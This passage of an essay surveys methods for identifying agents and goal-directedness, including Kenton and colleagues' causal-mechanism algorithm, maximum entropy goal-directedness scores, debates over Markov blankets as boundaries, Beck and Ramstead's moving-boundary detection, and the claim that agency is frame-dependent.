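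To draw an arrow, however, Algorithm 1 has to hold every other mechanism fixed. Suppose the experimenter fixes the rule for the left square, so that it contains the mouse in 25% of rounds, and then moves the cheese to the left. The right square's share falls from 75% to 25%. The two shares add up to 50%, so in at least half the rounds there is no mouse in either square. If the experimenter instead fixes the right square's share at 75%, the left square's share rises to 75% when the cheese moves, so in at least half the rounds there is a mouse in each square.

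No experiment on a single mouse can do this. Treating the squares as separate variables also breaks the advice that variables should be logically independent, because a mouse in the left square can't also be in the right one. But in a computer simulation, somebody could copy and delete mice. Both squares would then pass the tests for a terminal arrow, since their rules respond to where the cheese is placed and stop responding once a coin decides whether the mouse gets any. The algorithm would label each square a decision and the cheese a utility. On a larger floor, every square within the mouse's reach could count as a decision.

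Darcy's guess is therefore roughly right for the squares and wrong for the cells. Even with the squares, the algorithm would assign all the decisions to one agent, because the decisions share a utility. Someone who knew nothing about mice would learn that something on the floor adapts to the cheese, but not that it is a small animal that is never in two places at once.

Adding a variable for which way the mouse moves restores the original answer. The variable is easy to define when every round starts in the middle square, but harder on a long corridor, where moving from square 7 to square 8 counts as "right" and so does moving from square 2 to square 3. To define it there, we have to find the mouse at one moment, find the same mouse at the next and compare its two positions. If there are two mice, we also have to tell them apart.

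Jørgensen and colleagues' framework mostly rules out such variables, because it builds each higher-level variable from a separate cluster of low-level ones. If every square has a single variable for its contents, a model can't include the movements of both a mouse and a cat that roam the same floor.

Still, the modeller only needs to recognise a moving object, which is less than the circularity objection claims. A rule that follows the mouse by its shape, or by the continuity of its path, would follow a marble equally well. The experiment would then show that the marble doesn't adapt. Algorithms published since 2023 are designed to find such objects automatically.

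### Everitt's reply: repeat the game

Everitt agreed with Carey that the method relies on a division of the variables. He replied that the division comes naturally when a game repeats, and that the paper should have given more prominence to an appendix about this. The appendix uses a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. Kenton and colleagues proceed as follows:

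1. They draw two rounds, each with a variable for the arm and one for the reward, and give all four variables a mechanism. The policy in round 2 depends on what happened in round 1, so arrows run from the first arm and the first reward to the mechanism for the second arm.
2. They leave out the first arm and the first reward. The odds of a reward in round 1 used to affect the later policy through the reward itself. With the reward gone, this influence becomes a direct arrow from one mechanism to another.
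3. They merge the two mechanisms for the arm into one, and likewise the two for the reward. Observing a merged mechanism means observing it in round 2, while intervening on it means setting it in both rounds.

The merged graph has a terminal arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy, so Algorithm 2 labels the arm as a decision and the reward as a utility.

Suppose arm A pays out 80% of the time and arm B 20%. The program picks an arm at random in round 1, keeps it if it paid out and otherwise switches. The probability that it plays A in round 2, having either tried A and won or tried B and lost, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 80%. If somebody swaps the odds, the probability falls to 20%, although the program's instructions stay the same. An observer who sees round 1 can describe those instructions as a fixed rule, "keep a winning arm and drop a losing one", while one who sees only round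 2 will find that the program's preference changes with the odds.

So Everitt is right that nobody has to label a policy in advance. The arrow between mechanisms appears because the model leaves out the past, as in the mouse's last round.

Merging also requires assuming that the arm in round 1 and the arm in round 2 are the same variable. This is harmless for a slot machine, because each pull starts a new round and the levers stay where they are. The mouse has rounds because the experimenter keeps putting it back in the middle. Anybody with a ruler and a clock can identify "the left square, one second after release" in every round, whether the experimenter releases a mouse or a marble.

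No one releases a wild mouse to start a round. A naturalist might count each fork in its path as a new round and merge the turns it takes there, but this treats the turns as repeated choices and so assumes much of what the experiment was meant to discover. The result could still prove the naturalist wrong. A stream also meets forks, for example, but moving the cheese would not change its course.

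Everitt saw the work's main value as clarifying concepts and did not think the method's practicality mattered much. He said that an experiment can help people think clearly even if they can run it only in principle.

### Too fine and too coarse

In the same discussion, Kenton answered a question about computing time, estimating that it grows as N² for N variables, roughly the number of pairs. But for each pair, the published procedure also runs through the possible settings of all the other variables. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has 380 ordered pairs, each with up to 2^18 = 262,144 settings of the rest, or about 100 million combinations. Kenton suggested coarse-graining the variables if the computation takes too long, and he was discussing this use of coarse-graining when he said he expected the presence of agency to survive.

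There is better support for the paper's caution that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether agents are found. The algorithm doesn't identify the mouse as an agent when the cells are fine enough to include its memory, and it can also miss the mouse when the variables are too coarse. Suppose a modeller groups "left" and "right" as "moved off". The mouse moves off in every round, wherever the cheese is, so the rule for this variable never changes and the algorithm finds no agent. A coarse-graining can preserve the agent only if it separates the options the agent switches between, and a modeller who doesn't know those options can't be sure that it does.

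### Measuring goal-directedness without mechanism variables

MacDermott and Everitt, who co-wrote the original paper, later tried to do without mechanism variables. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Their example is a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then moves towards or away from it. A modeller can treat the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or the placement of the cheese as a mechanism to which the mouse's policy adapts. They regard these as essentially the same model, yet the earlier algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms.

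Darcy had made a similar point about a program trained with the cheese always on the left. The program might have learned to go left or to go wherever it sees cheese. Either policy would be fixed after training, but Darcy was inclined to call the program an agent only if it had learned to follow the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. Following Dennett, they count a variable as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it serves some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

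The prediction has to allow for imperfect agents. For each level of average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. These "maximum entropy" policies assume nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it does. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | inputs to D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

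Here π* is any of the maximum entropy policies, D is a decision and n_D is its number of options. The first logarithm measures how well π* predicts the choice, and the second measures how well uniform guessing predicts it. E_π averages the difference over what the system actually does. The score is the best π*'s total advantage over guessing across all decisions.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best π* also gives that move an 80% probability. The average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does one whose moves can't affect whether it gets cheese. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is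 equally unlikely to be an accident.

The score can be read as an amount of evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 rounds out of 20, this favours the goal over guessing by about 47 to 1.

An analyst who doesn't know the utility function can name target variables instead, and use the highest score among all utility functions that depend on them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively only three utility functions to check, which favour getting it, favour not getting it, or are indifferent. The utility function is then a hypothesis about the mouse, so the modeller doesn't have to include a utility node. Jørgensen and colleagues also avoid such nodes. They imagine one agent who wants more bicycles in the world and another who wants fewer. Their separate utility nodes would be linked by logic, not by cause and effect.

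MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that helps when a modeller has omitted a variable. If a decision affects a distant outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the decision scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome. If an agent cares about what happens next week, an analyst can therefore find evidence of this in how the agent affects what happens tomorrow.

They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points in the top right. The squares between these corners form a cliff. The player loses 10 points on each cliff square and 1 point on each of the other squares. Thirty per cent of the time, wind blows the player one extra square towards the cliff. In the first experiment, the player made random moves at some steps and the best available moves at the rest.

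| Steps with a random move | Score for the game's own points | Score with the utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

In the second experiment, the player always made the best moves, and the researchers enlarged the goal. The score for the game's own points fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Reaching a bigger goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies do well at it. When the utility function was unknown, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The player kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the official one. With one goal square, the search for an unknown utility function found only 34.3, below the 37.8 for the game's own points. The search can miss the best candidate, which probably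 explains the lower score.

The measure works better than the earlier algorithms when the mouse is drawn as squares. Suppose the cheese is equally often on either side and the mouse always goes to it. We can treat the contents of the two squares as decisions and getting the cheese as the target. The goal perfectly predicts a mouse in the square with the cheese, which contributes 0.69. It predicts nothing about the other square, because a second mouse there would not affect the target. The total is 0.69, the same as for a single variable with the values "towards" and "away". But the calculation must still include policies that put the mouse in both squares or in neither.

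Somebody still has to propose which variables are decisions and which are targets, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on this choice. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the modeller leaves out the variable that a system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

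Like Orseau and colleagues' test, the measure depends only on what a system actually does. A timer that waters Jones's lawn every day scores 0.69 for green grass, as high as a gardener who waters it every day to keep it green. Kenton and colleagues could tell the two apart by planting grass that needs no water. MacDermott and colleagues call this reliance on observed conditions the main drawback of their measure, and suggest that applying it to the results of interventions might help.

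Everitt's later work with language models also leaves the choice of variables to the researcher. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 at building a tower if it fully uses the abilities it has. The researcher must specify the task, the measure of success and the relevant capabilities beforehand.

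*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. The score's dependence on targets is not enough to establish this, because two people who agree on the decisions, the targets and the data will get the same score, as with the labels that the earlier algorithms assign.

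### Search first, test afterwards

A defender of the causal approach can reply that choosing variables and testing them for agency are separate tasks. A program could search for candidate variables using a rule that never mentions agents, such as one that favours groupings with high effective information or shapes that persist as they move. An experiment could then determine which candidates are decisions.

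*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) divides the problem in a similar way. It first requires a stable object with an inside and an outside, then tests whether the object's available actions affect the outside, measured by how much information they can transmit to its later states. A mouse that can go left or right transmits one bit per move on a dry floor, but only 0.19 bits on ice where it slips a quarter of the time. Something with only one possible action transmits nothing, even if it is constantly active. The paper includes control cases to catch such false positives, including a system that merely follows an outside schedule.

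If a search of this kind works, it refutes the claim that a modeller must already see the agent to select the right function. The program would pick out the mouse's movements and the marble's for the same reason, but only the mouse's would pass the test. It could also find agents that nobody had thought to propose. The other premises of the circularity objection would remain true, because no node of the physical-level graph would be an agent and the search would still have to construct higher-level variables.

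Finding the right variables is difficult, however. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls it the crux of causal discovery in science, because observations often arrive as images or other raw measurements. Researchers have proved that programs can recover the right variables under various conditions, but have not managed to extend these guarantees to open-ended scientific problems.

The usual rules for choosing variables also make agents harder to find. One rule is to prefer variables with independent mechanisms, an assumption that agents violate. Another is to prefer variables for which most mechanisms stay the same when conditions change. The mouse fits this rule poorly too, because its policy changes whenever the placement of the cheese does. A model that includes the mouse's memory accounts for the same events with a single changed mechanism, so these rules would tend to favour that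 model, in which the experiment detects no agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on independent mechanisms are suitable only for systems without agents. They hope that their algorithm can identify the mechanisms that violate independence, but it needs a list of variables before it can start.

Testing many candidates also produces false alarms. If a search returns 10,000 variables, none of them a decision, and the test wrongly detects a response 1% of the time, about 100 will look like decisions. Each test requires changing the world and waiting for any learning to settle, which may take hundreds of rounds for a mouse. Experimenters may have no way to intervene on some candidates.

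Somebody also has to choose the search rule. A researcher who tries one rule after another until one identifies the mouse is relying on their knowledge of mice. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a rule, like calibrating a thermometer in ice water, if the researcher then applies the rule unchanged to systems in which they don't know where the agents are.

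## 2023 to 2025: agents that move, and whether a Markov blanket can follow them

We could search for boundaries using a rule that doesn't refer to agents. A mouse, a marble and Mr Jones each have a surface that anything passing between inside and outside must cross. A Markov blanket describes such a surface using only probabilities, so a computer could in principle look for one without any information about what it encloses. But Jones walks around his garden, and it isn't obvious that a Markov blanket can move with him.

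### A blanket in a graph of five nodes

Suppose rain is the inside in Pearl's graph of season, rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slipperiness. Its Markov blanket consists of its direct causes (season), its direct effects (wet pavement) and the other direct causes of those effects (sprinkler). Only slipperiness is outside. Anyone who knows the three blanket variables learns nothing more about the rain from whether the pavement is slippery.

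Rain's Markov blanket has to include the sprinkler, even though no arrow joins the two, because the sprinkler carries information about rain once we know the pavement is wet. Suppose it is the dry season, when rain falls on 10% of days and the sprinkler runs on 80%, and nothing else wets the pavement. Somebody who sees a wet pavement should put the chance of rain at about 12%. If they then find the sprinkler off, it must have rained, and if they find it on, the chance drops back to 10%.

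Every other node has a Markov blanket too. The blanket of wet pavement consists of rain, sprinkler and slipperiness, and season lies outside it. Nothing in the graph singles out one of these blankets, so somebody has to choose which nodes are inside before identifying the blanket around them.

### From 2013: blankets as the edges of living things

In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston used Markov blankets to describe the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, examine his main demonstration, a simulated "primordial soup":

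1. Particles drift through a viscous fluid and push and pull one another over short distances. A third of them exert no electrochemical force on the rest. The particles settle into a blob.
2. Friston draws an arrow from one particle to another wherever the first affects the second electrochemically.
3. He takes the eight most densely connected particles as the inside.
4. He traces their causes, their effects and the other causes of their effects. These particles form the blanket, which he divides into "sensory" and "active" particles.

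When he colours the particles accordingly, the blanket surrounds the inner eight like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, because particles that interact only at short range mostly affect, and are affected by, their neighbours. They also ask why the arrows represent only the electrochemical forces in the simulation. Choosing different arrows or different inner particles could give a different blanket.

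Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that Friston and his followers treat a feature of a model as a feature of the world. Conditional independence is a property of a network that somebody has drawn, yet some of this literature describes the blanket as something an organism has, must maintain and can lose, like a cell membrane. They accept Markov blankets as a tool for simplifying calculations, but argue that any conclusion about where a mind or an organism really ends needs premises that the mathematics does not supply.

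Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, reply that a blanket can represent a real boundary even if the organism does not literally have a Markov blanket. This seems fair, since a contour line on a map represents a real slope even though the hill has no line on it. But their reply doesn't help anyone discover boundaries using blankets, because the modeller still has to choose the variables and decide which are inside.

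Living things and their surroundings keep affecting each other, and Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue that this feedback couples the two so thoroughly that true Markov blankets are highly unusual. If two rooms exchange heat only through a shared wall, someone who knows the present temperature of both faces of the wall can still learn about one room from the other, because the wall's earlier temperatures affected both rooms. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, therefore require independence given the boundary's whole history, not just its present state. The rooms would be independent given a full temperature record for both faces, but not given a record for one thin sheet that both rooms heat directly. The sheet's temperature is a shared effect, and knowing a shared effect can make its causes informative about each other, which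 is also why the sprinkler had to be in the blanket of the rain.

### A grasshopper with two ways to jump

These criticisms would apply even if living things never moved, but Sam Eisenstat's argument, which Abram Demski published in November 2023, is about things that move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions depending on what it senses.

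In a physical-level graph, a Markov blanket is a set of cells at particular moments, and the set is the same however events turn out. Before the hop, one can draw a blanket around the cells the grasshopper occupies. After the hop, the grasshopper is on the left in some possible histories and on the right in others. A blanket around both landing places always contains a grasshopper-sized volume of empty air. A blanket around neither misses the grasshopper, and a blanket around only the left-hand place misses it whenever it goes right.

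Finding out which way it went doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities in the model, and the model includes both hops. If someone updated the model with the value of every variable, any set of nodes would trivially count as a blanket, because variables with known values give no further information about each other.

The argument applies to things that go different ways in response to their surroundings, which includes almost everything anyone would call an agent. It does not affect a stone, or a marble that rolls along a known path at a known speed, because one can enclose the right cells in advance. The only way Demski saw to keep using Markov blankets was to start from a model that already has a node for the agent.

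### Variables that go where the grasshopper goes

John Wentworth replied that Demski's idea of a blanket was too narrow. He said a blanket can be any variable that makes one part of the world independent of another once its value is known, not just a set of nodes in the causal graph. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" could be part of such a blanket. Computing it means finding the grasshopper among the cells and reading the temperature at its surface. The calculation uses different cells depending on which way the grasshopper hops, but it is still a single function of all the cells.

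Wentworth then raised the objection he had expected from Demski, that anyone who knows which function of the variables is the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Wentworth considered this basically correct. He still thought that agents' boundaries are Markov blankets, but concluded that the simplest version of the idea lacks a way to specify where the agent is.

Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that variables such as skin temperature and the light falling on the skin together form a Markov blanket without knowing where the skin is.

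Demski is right that a rule for finding an agent doesn't require knowing where the agent is. Similarly, a person can understand the phrase "the tallest person in the room" without knowing who that is, and the phrase refers to somebody different when the guests change. But only a person or program that can tell skin from leaves can apply a rule that mentions skin, so Demski's answer still requires knowing what to look for. A rule about surfaces in general would require less knowledge, but it would also apply to pebbles.

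The blanket must include whatever crosses the surface in either direction. For example, if the grasshopper remembers hopping left, its memory is evidence of which part of the garden is now empty. The blanket must therefore include the push of the grasshopper's legs, which explains both the memory and the new position.

Demski added a note to the essay accepting that it had unnecessarily assumed that a Markov blanket must relate neatly to a causal model, and changed the title so that the claim no longer covered "non-causal" blankets. According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions.

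Demski guessed that if we no longer build the blanket out of the causal graph, we lose its causal properties. Independence has no direction, so if light on the eye makes the inside of the grasshopper independent of the garden, we still can't tell whether the garden acts on the grasshopper through the light or the grasshopper acts on the garden. We need that direction to distinguish what an agent perceives from what it does. Interventions also become ambiguous. An experimenter could raise the skin temperature by warming the air or by carrying the grasshopper into the sun, and these would have different effects on everything else.

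Another commenter suggested recovering causality by treating the blanket variables as part of a higher-level causal model, with a mapping that matches interventions at the two levels, as Rubenstein and colleagues require. But someone would still have to find such a mapping, and fixed clusters of cells can't follow a grasshopper or Jones's hand as it moves.

### Boundaries that leak and have a direction

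Demski aimed his essay mainly at the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who wanted a boundary with inputs and outputs. Critch had proposed one in late 2022 in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. His proposal divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four features: the inside of a living system (V), the active part of its boundary (A), the passive part (P) and the environment (E). The inside mainly controls the active part, and the environment mainly controls the passive part. These features need not correspond to distinct regions of space, so they could follow something that moves.

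Critch does not require a perfect seal. Instead, two quantities measure how much information crosses the boundary without going through the proper channel:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the value at the next moment, and I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits Y provides about X to someone who already knows Z. One can then average over time or take the worst moment. Both quantities are zero for a perfect boundary.

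Suppose a toxin surrounds a cell half the time, and the cell cannot sense it. When the toxin is present, it has a 10% chance of seeping through the membrane and poisoning the inside. The infiltration is the information gained about whether the inside is poisoned at the next moment from knowing whether the toxin was present, which here is about 0.05 bits. If the toxin always seeped in when present, it would be 1 bit.

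Critch also uses decision rules, which take the current state of the inside and boundary and give probabilities for the next state of the inside and the boundary's active part. A living system is one that some such rule continues to describe well, partly because the system's own actions keep its boundary intact. But any function of this form counts as a decision rule, including one that changes nothing, so a pebble would probably meet this condition. Critch avoids the word "agent" here because many living systems are not very agentic.

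In a comment on the post, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant agreed with most of it but wanted to treat insides and boundaries "as features of the world rather than sets of nodes". He added that his own framework for doing this could not yet represent which way information flows, and Demski ran into the same problem a year later.

### How much of Eisenstat's argument survives

Eisenstat was right that no fixed set of cells contains all of a hopping grasshopper and nothing else. A test that searches the physical-level graph for a blanket made of that graph's nodes will therefore fail for most agents. This doesn't show that the model needs a ready-made node for the grasshopper, because a function of the cells can track it as it moves. The argument somewhat supports the claim that finding agents requires higher-level variables, but not the claim that agents must be primitive nodes. Neither side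 of the exchange offered a way to find the right functions.

An earlier academic paper, *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), avoided the problem in a different way. It represents a thing by the values that a set of variables takes, rather than by the set itself. The grasshopper that hops left is one pattern of values, and the grasshopper that hops right is another pattern in partly different cells, so no single set of cells has to contain both. The two patterns agree up to the hop, which is a reason to treat them as two possible futures of the same grasshopper.

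In his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Martin Biehl requires any definition of an entity to allow for things that move from one variable to another and things that turn out differently in different histories. He proposes to count a pattern as an entity if its parts make one another more likely however the pattern is divided. He calculated all such patterns for two tiny systems and found both kinds of behaviour, but acknowledges that little can be learned about agents from systems this small. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* takes the set of entities as given.

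### Labels that change while the places stay put

Beck and Ramstead wrote a program to look for moving boundaries in data. They agree with the critics that blankets are too common to identify objects. In a row of cells where each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours an instant earlier, the blanket of a single cell at a single instant consists of three cells an instant earlier, three an instant later and four at the same instant. A cell has such a blanket whether it lies in empty air or inside a grasshopper.

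Friston's followers had dealt with this by counting only blankets that stay attached to the same matter. Beck and Ramstead object that this rule excludes a flame, because the burning material keeps changing, but allows any stretch of an unlit fuse to count as a thing. They propose instead to choose the boundaries that give the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

The program receives readings from many places or particles over time. It assumes that a few hidden higher-level variables produce these readings: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior of an object. Every place also has a label at every moment, which says whether it currently belongs to the environment, the boundary or the interior. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested, the model is roughly:

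next (s, b, z) = a linear function of (s, b, z) + noise

reading at a place = a linear function of the variable matching its label + noise

In the model, s and z can affect each other only through b. A place also can't change from environment to interior without first being boundary. When a flame travels along a fuse, each place's label changes as the flame passes.

Checking every possible boundary would be hopeless, since the number of blankets grows explosively with the number of parts even when nothing moves. The program instead starts with a guess and improves it:

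1. Using its current estimates of s, b and z, it calculates how probable each label is for each place throughout the recording.
2. Using those labels, it re-estimates the paths of s, b and z.
3. It adjusts the linear functions, the noise levels and the chances of changing label.
4. It repeats these steps, 50 times in the published tests.

For example, suppose a place on the fuse has a temperature of 0.8. The current estimates predict 0.2 for the environment, 0.5 for the boundary and 0.9 for the interior, each with a typical error of 0.2. If the labels were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 1%, 27% and 72%. But if the place was almost certainly environment an instant ago, it can't be interior yet, so boundary is the most probable label.

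The program gives a result a higher score for fitting the data and a lower score for unnecessary complexity. Because a run can end in a poor solution, Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each system and reported the highest-scoring run.

### A cradle, a fuse, an orbit and a cell

They first simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls. When a ball at one end swings down and hits the row, the ball at the other end flies up. They set between zero and three balls swinging. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. In the new program's most common solution, the swinging balls were the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly still balls were the environment. Balls became part of the boundary only briefly, as they collided. In its second most common solution, the still balls were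 the boundary, the ball swinging on one side was the object, and the ball swinging on the other was the environment. Balls that moved together always shared a label.

The second simulation was of a burning fuse. The program received the temperature and the amounts of fuel and oxygen at 200 places and 800 moments, for 200 flames. Some flames burned steadily, some sped up and slowed down, and some went out. The program labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the burned and unburned fuse as the environment. In one example the flame died partway through, and the program then stopped labelling anything as the object. Some runs gave worse answers, such as labelling the burned section as the object, but these had lower scores.

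The third system was the Lorenz attractor, the path of a single point that circles one of two centres and switches between them unpredictably. The program labelled the point "object" while it circled the left-hand centre, "environment" while it circled the right-hand one, and "boundary" as it crossed over.

The last test used a simulation in which a disordered soup of particles gathers into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The membrane later grows rotating arms, and the nucleus tightens. Beck and Ramstead allowed the program up to 11 objects, and in the run they present it used five: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing from one object to another.

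### How much the program had to be told

The program's labels followed objects whose material changed, although nobody had told it which places were on fire or which balls were swinging. The same settings worked for flames that took different courses. This is close to what Eisenstat's argument requires, because the labels depend on what happened in each case rather than marking a fixed set of nodes. It is also evidence against the claim that somebody must recognise an object before choosing the function that picks it out. The flame's position is a function of hundreds of readings, and the program found it by fitting a model that contains nothing specific to flames.

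The program did need other information. Beck and Ramstead chose the readings, and a fuse described only by its colour might have given a different answer. They also set the maximum number of objects, which was one in the first three tests and 11 in the last. The program left six of the 11 unused, so the maximum doesn't have to be exact. But it can't be too low, and someone who doesn't know what a garden contains would have to guess it. In the last test, they also restricted how each object could relate to the particles, to encourage the program to find compact objects.

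The program assumes that a boundary exists, so a labelled boundary is not evidence of a Markov blanket in the physical system. In the usual solution for the cradle, no ball is labelled boundary most of the time, yet the boundary variable stays in the model. The Lorenz result gives a stronger reason for caution, because the program divided the movements of one point into an object and an environment where most people would see two phases of the same motion. Bruineberg and colleagues would call this a boundary in the model rather than in the physical system. Beck and Ramstead largely agree, saying that labels have no special metaphysical status and are good if they make the data easier to compress and predict, which is close to Dennett's account of patterns.

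By that standard, the results are incomplete. Beck and Ramstead warn that their program divides systems sensibly but can't be relied on to predict them. It treats complicated dynamics as noise, and without fresh data its labels soon become uninformative. They tested it on four simple simulations, none containing anything people would ordinarily say makes choices.

Size may be less of an obstacle here than for methods that list every possible grouping, because each place has its own sequence of labels and the work in one round grows roughly in proportion to the number of places. A garden of 300,000 cubes would be a large problem but not an impossible one. The greater risk is that the program would settle on a poor division of the garden, or on a reasonable one that treats Jones as part of the environment.

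### Why an object is not yet an agent

One can turn the history of a boundary into something that looks like a policy. If one knows how the active part of the boundary responds to what has reached the sensory part, one can calculate the probability of each action given earlier inputs. Beck and Ramstead point out that this works equally well from the other side, so the environment has a "policy" too. A flame and its fuse, for example, respond to each other equally lawfully. In the cradle and the Lorenz attractor, one could swap the names "object" and "environment" without making the description any worse, and likewise a program that found the boundary around Jones would not show which side of it the gardener was on.

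Kenton and colleagues would conclude that the flame isn't an agent, even though it moves towards unburned fuel as if it wanted it, because it doesn't adapt when its behaviour starts to have different effects. If somebody treated the fuse so that burning quickly put the flame out, the flame would still burn quickly and go out, and so would the next one. The program's recordings alone could not have shown this failure to adapt, because nobody had changed the effects of the flame's behaviour.

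A search that returns flames as well as mice could still be useful as a first stage, because an experimenter can discard the flames with a later test. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a forum post from December 2025, looks for a way to find agents in raw data without starting from any unit already known to be an agent. It argues that missing an agent is more dangerous than mistaking something else for one.

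The two stages are hard to combine, however. Beck and Ramstead define a type of object by how its boundary behaves, and their program gave the simulated membrane a new label when it grew arms. It might likewise give a mouse a new label after the cheese moves and the mouse learns to go left. But the causal test only works if the mouse counts as the same object before and after, because the change in its behaviour is the evidence that it is an agent. Tracking the mouse along its continuous path would solve this, but the program would then need a rule for when an object remains the same despite a change in behaviour.

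It would also have to determine what belongs to the object. The balls that swung together in the cradle always shared a label. By the same reasoning, Jones's gloves would probably count as part of him until he took them off, and a mouse asleep in his pocket would count as part of him too.

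## 2025 and 2026: is agency relative to a frame?

Earlier researchers had to make choices before they could look for agents. Orseau and colleagues chose the triangle, Kenton and colleagues chose the variables, and Beck and Ramstead chose the readings they gave their program. In February 2025, David Abel and fifteen co-authors, nearly all at Google DeepMind, argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can avoid such choices. They claimed that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a "reference frame", a set of commitments that the person measuring makes beforehand. One of them, Jonathan Richens, had also worked on Kenton and colleagues' paper.

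### Four conditions, four choices

Abel and colleagues build on a definition that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published in 2009. It had three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry (roughly, that the system drives its dealings with its surroundings) and normativity. Abel and colleagues split normativity into having goals and adapting to pursue them, which gives four conditions:

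1. Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system's actions originate in the system itself.
3. Normativity: the system has goals or norms that regulate what it does.
4. Adaptivity: the system steers what happens to it in light of those goals.

They argue that each condition needs a prior choice, which for individuality is where to draw the boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what they are doing with it. A boundary around a learning program could enclose its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Nan Jiang had earlier shown that the program's best policy can depend on the boundary chosen. A narrow boundary around a thermostat makes its action closing a switch, while a boundary that includes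 the heater makes its action heating the room.

According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings so that no outside observer would have to. Abel and colleagues change this condition by having the observer draw the boundary, so it's unsurprising that individuality depends on the observer's choice.

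The second condition needs a choice of causal variables. A bird is the source of its flapping, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. To distinguish such cases, Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' method, whose labels depend on the variables in the model. They claim that the method sometimes finds an agent with one plausible set of variables but not with another. The thermometer blueprint doesn't show this, because someone is designing for a purpose in all three models. The mouse on the ice comes closer, because the experiment doesn't identify the mouse as an agent if the modeller groups "left" and "right" as "moved off". But that modeller has overlooked a response anyone could measure, which is more a gap in the data than a difference of viewpoint.

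The third condition requires someone to decide which goals are meaningful. Otherwise, one could say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of outputting 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One could also attribute to any system a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of whether the description is useful.

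The fourth condition depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A sprinkler controller that waters on dry days and stops on wet ones changes its output with the weather, but it follows the same rule all year. An observer will call it adaptive if they count any change of output, but not if they require a change of rule.

### How far the argument reaches

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one, though they think the building blocks for both exist.

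Their conclusion could mean that every judgment of agency requires a frame, or that the judgment changes with the frame. The second claim is much stronger. They argue that boundaries and goals depend on the frame in "nearly all" systems, adaptivity in "many", and the source of action only in some cases. It could therefore still be true that Jones is an agent, and a pebble is not, in every frame worth using.

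They reason that agency is relative because it requires all the conditions and each condition is relative. This argument works if one can make the four choices independently. Someone could then call the thermostat an agent by using lenient standards throughout, or deny that it is one by making a single standard strict. But the choices may interact. If every boundary that makes a system the source of its actions also deprives it of a meaningful goal, the system is not an agent in any frame, even though each condition taken alone is met in some frames and not in others.

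### A necessary choice need not be arbitrary

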